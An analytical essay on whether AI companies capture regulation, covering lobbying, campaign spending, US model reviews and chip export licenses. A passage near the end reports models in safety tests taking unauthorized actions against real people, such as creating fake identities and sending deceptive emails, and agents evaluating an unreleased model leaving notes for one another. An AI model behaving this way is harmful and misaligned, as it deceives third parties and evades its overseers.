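Peltzman concluded that producers gain most from regulation when their industry is competitive, because prices start out low. This supports R Street's point that competition gives AI companies a reason to want protection, though having a reason doesn't mean they have acted on it.

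Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) is about what people spend to get a license. India and Turkey limited imports by license, so holders could sell scarce goods for far more than they had paid. Where officials gave out licenses in proportion to factory size, manufacturers built capacity they had no other use for. On the lake, where each of ten free permits was worth $400,000, applicants might together spend close to $4 million trying to get one.

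Krueger estimated that rents from Indian government controls came to 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, with about 70 percent of those rents coming from import licenses. She put the rents from import licenses alone at about 15 percent of Turkey's national output in 1968. These figures measure the value of the licenses, which equals the waste only if competition for them used up their whole value, as Krueger's theory predicts but she didn't test. A bribe, for example, only transfers money from an importer to an official, although people may waste years competing for the job that attracts the bribes.

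### A test for capture

Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained under it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that a plausible story of this kind is far from proof. One of their examples is a limit on cotton dust in American textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that the large mills stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and he presumed that they liked how the cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because the public supports it, or because the filibuster and the veto make any law hard to change.

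In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had recently created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to them. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. But it is evidence only of what one man with a stake in the outcome expected the commission to do, which may differ from what it did.

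Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires that capture come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove capture, a researcher must first describe what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence could disprove the description. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, the researcher must present evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

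By this test, the gains that Ryan found for existing cement producers after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments don't amount to capture on their own. Capture would also require that the producers pushed for the new permit rules and that the rules served the public badly.

Capture also comes in degrees, as Carpenter explains in ProMarket. In the book's terms, capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule at all, and weak if the industry has made a useful rule less useful. Proof of weak capture is therefore a reason to repair the rule, but doesn't show that the government should abolish it.

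### Homeowners and planning meetings

In land use, the incumbents with the most influence are often residents. The economist William Fischel argued in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001) that homeowners dominate the politics of American suburbs because most of their wealth is in one house, which they can't insure against a decline in the neighborhood. Suppose a proposed apartment building has a 90 percent chance of adding $10,000 to a nearby house's value and a 10 percent chance of cutting it by $80,000. On average the owner would gain $1,000. But an owner with few other savings might still fight the project, much as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

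Fischel's theory explains why homeowners may fiercely oppose even a project that would probably do no harm. It fits small suburbs better than large cities, where homeowners may be a minority of voters and developers have more influence.

Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied who speaks at planning and zoning meetings. For *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), they collected minutes from 97 Massachusetts cities and towns and used the names and addresses often listed there to match speakers to voter and property records. About 63 percent of the people who commented on new housing opposed it, and about 15 percent supported it. Roughly three-quarters of the commenters owned their homes, compared with fewer than half of registered voters. The commenters were also older and more often male.

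The speakers at board meetings didn't represent the wider electorate. In 2010, 58 percent of Massachusetts voters voted to keep a state law that helps developers of affordable housing get around local zoning. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of those voters may have supported affordable housing in principle but not next door. The minutes also don't prove that the speakers changed the boards' decisions, although the book describes projects that shrank or stalled after neighbors demanded more studies or threatened to sue.

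Residents aren't the regulated industry, so their influence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, even if its effect on newcomers is the same. Ball raises a similar possibility for AI, where teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may lose income to the technology and could press a central regulator to hold it back. The regulator might then refuse licenses over the AI companies' objections, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

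### Bribery in Los Angeles

Some influence over permits is criminal. José Huizar represented downtown Los Angeles on the city council and chaired the committee that reviewed large building projects. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy and tax evasion, and the next year a federal judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison. A hotel owner who wanted to build a 77-story tower had given him more than $1 million in benefits, including gambling chips. Another developer, Dae Yong Lee, paid $500,000 in cash for help with a labor group's appeal that was delaying an apartment project.

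Lee's payment gives a rough idea of what a favorable decision was worth to one developer. It also shows how discretion gives officials something to sell. If Lee had been able to build by right, Huizar would have had much less to offer.

But the developers were mostly buying approval for their own buildings, not a rule to keep others from building. The case is closer to the competition for licenses that Krueger described than to an industry obtaining the regulation it wants. The bribes prove intent and action, but the harm is less clear because some of the buildings might have deserved approval anyway. It is clearer where a developer supported a campaign fund for Huizar's wife and got his help reducing the affordable housing it had to provide.

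### What AI policy experts reported

No comparable records exist for AI, so researchers have had to ask people who watch the process. Wei, Ezell and colleagues report on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They looked at a list of ways industry might influence policy and said which mattered most.

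| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Executives' status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of these channels are harder to see than bribes or donations, which only four experts considered important at the time. For instance, companies withhold details about their models and then give officials favorable examples. University researchers need the companies' computers to study large models, which tends to steer them toward questions the companies care about. A company may also find academics who already sincerely agree with it and help them be heard.

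Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had yet to make much money from their products and so weren't trying to protect a market. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first argument is much weaker now that the leading developers have large revenues to protect. The second still holds at the top of the market, but not for developers just above a threshold of 10^25 operations, whose training runs cost far less.

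Most of the experts didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, and Wei and colleagues agree that it was too early to say so. Their counts also show only how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and they chose the interviewees partly for convenience. The study is most useful for showing later researchers where to look.

### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the second quarter of 2026, Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted nearly $6 million in lobbying by Meta, $5.3 million by Alphabet (Google's parent company), about $3 million by Microsoft, $1.97 million by Anthropic and $1.2 million by OpenAI. The biggest spenders also lobby on many issues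 besides AI. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

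These are small sums next to what a protected market might be worth. At the third-quarter rate, the three companies would spend $30 million a year. If they expected a license to raise their combined profits by $1 billion a year, Krueger's theory would predict much heavier spending. Perhaps they don't expect a license to be so profitable, or don't think lobbying would get them one. Most of their influence may also never appear in lobbying disclosures, as the interviews suggest.

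Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $79 million from AI interests across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another big donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

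Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost. The AI networks' success in safe seats shows little about what their money achieved. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

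Unspent money may also influence legislators. As of June, Meta had $65 million in two political committees that were still dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. A legislator who knows about such a fund might drop a bill even if none of the money is spent, and a tally of campaign spending would not show that influence.

The industry does not appear united behind licensing. The biggest network was trying to prevent strict rules, and the law that made Bores a target imposes duties on Anthropic itself.

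### How OpenAI and Anthropic draft rules for themselves

Companies can also shape the law by writing rules for themselves that legislators later adopt. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Each lists dangerous abilities the company will test for and precautions it will take if it finds them. Two years later, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow plans much like these. In early 2024, some experts in Wei and colleagues' study were already worried that such policies were setting the agenda for regulation.

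A former congressional staffer said that if the law requires what a large company already does, the company avoids spending more while its competitors have to pay to reach the same level. But there is also an innocent explanation, which is that legislators needed something to copy and the companies had the only working examples. A legislature would probably have looked at those examples even without lobbying.

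OpenAI's record is hard to reconcile with a steady plan to win a protected market. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems under the AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Over the same period, Anthropic moved the other way, from supporting disclosure toward supporting mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

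Smaller companies lobby for favorable rules too. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped found the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned this case. If such an exemption left a dangerous model unchecked, the new entrant would have influenced the rule against the public interest.

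Ball wrote in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers to competition in recent decades, and OpenAI's retreat from licensing fits that. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, is more critical of the companies, arguing that they don't need to capture AI regulation because they originated it. This could still count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which covers making laws as well as enforcing them. But the company would have to have steered the law away from the public interest, not just proposed it first.

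### An industry divided over open weights

The companies disagree most openly about models that anyone can download. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz were among the 25 initial signers of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter opposing premature restrictions on open-weight models. They concede that once weights are public, the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

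The signers would also profit from the wide use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would rather not pay a frontier developer for every task. The letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique, which helps companies that want to learn cheaply from a leading developer's model. These interests don't make the signers' arguments wrong, but the companies have as much of a stake in weak rules as a license holder would have in strict ones.

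Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers of the letter by August 2, including Amazon and, belatedly, OpenAI. Anthropic didn't sign. Three days after the letter came out, it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. That crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from rivals that copy its work.

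A regulator hearing from all these companies would face pressure from both sides. That is closer to Peltzman's account than to Stigler's, and it gives officials some protection, because each side has an incentive to expose the other's weak arguments. The protection fails wherever the companies agree, such as on keeping audits cheap. Wei and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes accuse others of seeking capture when doing so serves their own interests.

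### The antitrust suit over slowing down

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development and left subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies coordinated largely on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a joint slowdown and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly responded in agreement. They also cite a July statement in which employees of several labs asked the government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

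The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. Their position follows a distinction in American law that goes back to the Noerr case of 1961. Truckers complained that railroads had run a publicity campaign against them and persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the campaign didn't violate antitrust law, because people may try to influence the government even when they mean to hurt a competitor. AI companies may therefore lobby together for a license that would keep rivals out, but they may not privately agree to hold back their products.

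Good intentions are a weak defense for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that it had banned competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. Proving that an agreement existed is harder for plaintiffs, because executives who praise an essay on the same day may each be giving their own opinion.

A joint slowdown could be profitable, because each company would save on research without fearing that the others would pull ahead. But companies that hadn't agreed to it could catch up in the meantime, so it would protect the leaders poorly unless it bound everyone. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging",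 according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Sacks had already accused them of wanting a cartel.

### Applying the test to AI

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts by defining the public interest, which is hard to do for AI. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals for regulation. They came closest to agreeing on preventing harm, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers look for the public interest in statutes. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, so for now a researcher would have to use state laws or propose a standard and defend it. One possible standard is that developers whose models pose the same danger should face the same duties.

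The claim that incumbents have captured AI licensing can't yet pass the second part of the test, because no licensing statute exists that could have departed from such a standard. The White House's model reviews have begun, but their framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill, which proves action, and the high bar the bill would set for blocking models may show what the company wants. But because the bill is only a draft, it can't show that policy has departed from the standard.

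There is more to test in cases where rules were weakened. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes before signing it that cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, which could have led to the changes. But the changes also brought the law closer to California's, which a governor might want without any lobbying. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need drafts, emails or testimony showing who asked for the lower fines and what Hochul would otherwise have signed.

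California's SB 1047 is a harder case. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. AI companies were not the bill's only critics. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize its compute threshold on grounds similar to Newsom's. If the criticism is right, the veto may have served the public as well as the companies.

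Nobody has yet shown that an AI company obtained a rule in order to shut out its rivals. That is weak reassurance, since most of the relevant conversations are private and the most valuable rules are still being written. If the antitrust suit reaches discovery, the plaintiffs may learn from internal documents what the companies hoped to gain from a slowdown, which lobbying disclosures don't reveal.

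## What US model reviews and chip export licenses show

No American law requires AI developers to get a license, but the executive branch already runs two permission systems. It reviews new models, a process officials describe as voluntary, and it requires chip makers to get a license to export their better products to China. Both systems are too new for studies like those of French shops or Los Angeles permits, but public records show something about who got permission and on what terms.

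### A review that companies could decline

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials had wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them. An earlier draft set a 90-day review, and the final order cut it to 30 days, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*.

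The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It says that nothing in the section containing this provision authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

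The order has no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. These tests should identify hacking risks better than counting operations would, and they could catch a distilled model that cost very little to train. But a developer can't tell from its budget whether the government will want to see its model. It can ask, though asking is probably easier for a company that already deals with intelligence agencies.

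The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could help officials find dangerous abilities earlier. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order relied on existing funding and did not specify who would do much of the technical work.

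### The June shutdown

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version. In practice, the controls took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

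Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit, and Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the program a de facto involuntary licensing system by June 26. OpenAI's statement documents the government's request, but the claim that OpenAI complied because it feared export controls is only a reasonable inference.

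Officially, the government doesn't approve releases. The order disclaims any power to do so, and the White House calls participation voluntary. The government would have trouble defending a mandatory permit system, which would need a basis in statute, as Just Security points out. Even the use of export law is open to challenge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that a model's future answers don't exist yet, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to information doesn't count as releasing it.

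OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic lost products it was already selling. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were retaliating against Anthropic for fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But officials may have learned of a danger only after Anthropic's release. Anthropic's security changes fit that explanation, although a company might make such changes just to get its products back. The Center for American Progress is critical but accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated the companies differently because their models were different.

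### Who gets a new model first

Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early customers. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. In mid-July, CNBC cited unnamed sources in reporting that the White House was taking over these decisions through a program called Gold Eagle. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both companies' partner lists now required government approval. Quartz (2026) is more tentative, saying the program "would" have that authority.

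Early access to a model that finds flaws in widely used software can let a security firm warn its clients before its competitors can. OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone at once, but during the limited release only customers on a list had access, so they shared the advantage of holding a scarce permission.

Government control could also spread access more widely. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own partners might prefer larger customers. But the administration hasn't published its list of trusted partners, so outsiders can't check whom it favors. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a president gives one political party early access before an election, though there is no public evidence that this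 has happened.

### Rules that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the review framework by their August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. On August 4 they met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others to discuss it. Forlini reports that "a variety of smaller companies" also attended. But Gold (2026) says in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

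A third account may reconcile the two. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. But the administration did not always exclude young companies. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, attended an earlier briefing on the planned order, according to *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* (Schwartz and Palazzolo).

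Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Companies are supposed to submit models that are almost ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in a secure environment that logs access and restricts it, even for the developer's employees.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Some people told Nolan that this would help companies that release them catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Both could be right about different customers, though European websites dropped small vendors after the GDPR, which gives some support to the fear about closed models.

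Twenty-eight organizations sent Trump a letter on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signers included Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture", and entrench those companies' models.

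The unequal access is fairly well documented, but the harm to competition is still a prediction. Nobody has publicly identified a small lab that lost a customer or delayed a model because it hadn't seen the framework. Unequal access alone also doesn't meet the test for capture, though the order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", which gave the companies that took part an opportunity to shape it.

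Earlier that month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for a copy of the framework and for records of the legal authority behind it. If the suit succeeds and the records include earlier drafts, researchers could see which companies' suggestions ended up in the framework.

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing details of the reviews would tell attackers what the government checks for. The Next Web, which notes that the administration hasn't made this argument publicly, replies that officials could reveal who conducts the review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. That seems right, because a start-up deciding when to launch needs to know whether it faces a 30-day wait much more than it needs to know what the tests contain.

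### What the reviews achieved

The clearest security gain is the work Anthropic did before its models returned, although outsiders cannot easily tell how much danger this removed. Nolan reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails.

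The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the tests don't show that customers' versions would do the same. The tests suggest that the safety of the released models depends heavily on those safeguards, so a government review would need to test how easily users can get around them, as well as what the models can do without them.

Reviewing models just before launch is also too late to prevent some dangers, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack to early May, when AI agents used to evaluate an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. If the framework leaves out open-weight models, it also does nothing about the Chinese releases that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most.

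So far the leading developers have borne most of the burden. Anthropic temporarily lost two products, and OpenAI waited 13 days between its limited release and its full launch, about 7 percent of a model's commercial life if it stays competitive for six months. Developers of less capable models seem to have faced no wait at all. This is evidence that requiring permission doesn't automatically protect incumbents. But the leaders have learned how the process works and whom to call, which could help them if officials later extend it to developers of less capable models.

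Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign customers. A 13-day wait is unlikely to have much effect on either, but an unexplained shutdown could do more harm, because foreign businesses may hesitate to depend on a model that the US government can suddenly cut off.

### An accord with six companies

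*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord on independent audits, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, also includes protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't. The same article reports that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

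On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire its auditor by December 31. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no penalties for missing the date. The deadlines are useful mainly because they give the public a date for checking whether the companies kept their word.

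The accord doesn't cap the number of developers, and a company that hasn't signed can still release a model or hire an auditor. But the six signers helped set the timetable for their own inspection. If Congress or large customers later adopt the accord's practices as a standard, smaller developers may have to follow procedures designed around much larger companies. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, but Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The MONITOR Act would put approval into law, which would at least give smaller developers a public text.

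### The diffusion rule's country quotas

Chip export rules have come much closer to a true quota. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through other countries. Buyers in the United States and 18 close allies would have faced few limits, while buyers in China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could have bought almost none of these chips.

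Most other countries, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia, each faced a cap through 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer didn't count toward the cap.

Large cloud companies could avoid the caps. A company based in the United States or a close ally could apply for a special status that let it build data centers in capped countries without using up those countries' allowances. The company had to meet security requirements, keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and put no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

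A cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 of them in India, while buyers without special status shared an allowance of 50,000. Local companies could apply for their own status, with tighter limits. The scarce permission would have gone mostly to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others, which could have rented computing power to Indian businesses while local competitors ran short of chips. But officials would have had a few large companies to inspect instead of hundreds of small ones.

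The large companies that the rule favored don't seem to have wanted it very much, perhaps because they expected to gain more from selling freely than from having weaker rivals. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule before it came out, and in February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly urged the new administration to loosen the limits on the capped countries.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its main requirements, so researchers can't measure how it would have affected prices, competition or smuggling. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described several possible replacements, including stricter licensing worldwide and controls aimed at smuggling centers in Southeast Asia.

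The withdrawn rule would also have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that this new category was the one that would have covered model weights. Without it, Commerce had a weaker legal basis for acting against Anthropic a year later.

### Licenses in return for a share of sales

The administration dealt with China separately. In April 2025 it stopped exports there of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, then reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Nvidia's finance chief said that month that no published regulation required the payment, Fortune (2025) reported, and the company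 warned investors that such a demand could help competitors that didn't have to pay.

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told lawmakers that Trump had first asked for 50 percent and Huang had countered with 15. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

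A January 2026 rule added requirements that Chinese buyers screen their own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). American law bars taxes on exports, so the chips would travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government could collect its share as an import tariff, Stocktwits' *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* reports.

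The rule also limited exports to China to half the number of chips sold in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. If officials apply that limit to each manufacturer's product, a company that sells a million of a chip in the United States could export 500,000 to China, while a newcomer that sells 10,000 could export only 5,000. A limit based on past sales favors companies that are already large, as India's import licenses favored manufacturers with big factories.

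### Who held the permission and who got the money

License records are usually confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some in November 2026. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved about 879,000, or 26 percent. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Some of the other applications may still have been pending rather than refused.

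US approval to export a chip did not guarantee a sale. The licenses appear in the records as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, but a Commerce official said in July that "very few" had gone to China and Hong Kong. H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter it reported in August. Nvidia also wrote down $400 million of unsold H200s, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). Chinese officials had first blocked imports of the chip and then allowed only small quantities.

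The licenses could have been worth much more. Suppose each H200 sells for $25,000 and costs $8,000 to make. The government's 25 percent share is $6,250, which leaves Nvidia $10,750 per chip. Selling all 580,000 would bring the government about $3.6 billion. At Trump's original 50 percent, Nvidia would keep $4,500 per chip before research and other costs. Huang told lawmakers that making a profit at that rate would be very difficult, though Nvidia stood to gain from a lower rate.

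Charging for a scarce permit, rather than giving it away as the town did on the lake, gives the public part of the rent. An auction would be a fairer way to charge, since anyone could bid and no official would need to negotiate with a favorite. Here, the president and one company's chief executive settled the price between them, though the administration later put conditions on the exports in a general rule.

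Payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that it restricts because they are dangerous. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". The government must have collected little on H200s so far, because sales have been small. If China began buying freely, a future administration that tightened the limits for security reasons would give up billions of dollars.

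Chinese buyers could also earn a rent. If Beijing let the chips in, Tencent, which has permission to buy 150,000, would have an advantage over a Chinese start-up without permission. American AI developers probably gain when their Chinese rivals have less computing power, even though the American companies hold no license and pay nothing. Chinese chip makers gain too, because both governments are keeping Nvidia out of much of the Chinese market.

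### What is documented about Nvidia's influence

Nvidia worked hard for these licenses. Huang met Trump and, separately, Republican senators on December 3, 2025, days before the H200 decision (Fortune, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Huang and Trump had met more than a dozen times to discuss the exports (Gill, 2025). Huang argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, which is a security argument as well as a commercial one.

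Members of both parties disagreed with the decision. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked Lutnick for the evidence behind it. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January 2026 for a bill to tighten chip licensing, despite White House opposition.

The Nvidia case comes closer to meeting the test for capture than anything in the record on AI model licensing. Nvidia's intent and actions are documented, and policy moved toward what it wanted, but whether the change hurt the public is still disputed. Even proof of capture here wouldn't show that incumbents use licenses to keep rivals out, because Nvidia was seeking looser limits on its own sales, not a barrier against other chip makers.

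More serious charges remain unproven. Three unnamed people told The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Representative Gregory Meeks says Huang told lawmakers that the White House had solicited a $25 million donation from Nvidia for a new ballroom, months before it allowed the sales, according to Davis (2026), in *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia’s China Chip Sales*. The timing justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the donation bought the license. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, are already investigating Nvidia's sales and the administration's licensing, as MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports. (Huang has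 since returned to his job.)

### What the chip controls did for security

Few H200s have reached China, as supporters of strict controls wanted. But the Commerce Department had approved hundreds of thousands of them, so China's own policy is a large part of the reason. If that policy changed, China could greatly increase its computing power under the existing licenses, unless US officials revoked them.

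Some restricted chips have reached Chinese developers anyway. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) says DeepSeek runs on advanced Nvidia chips that American law bars from export to China. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of diverting chips to China, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Nvidia has said it doesn't see widespread smuggling.

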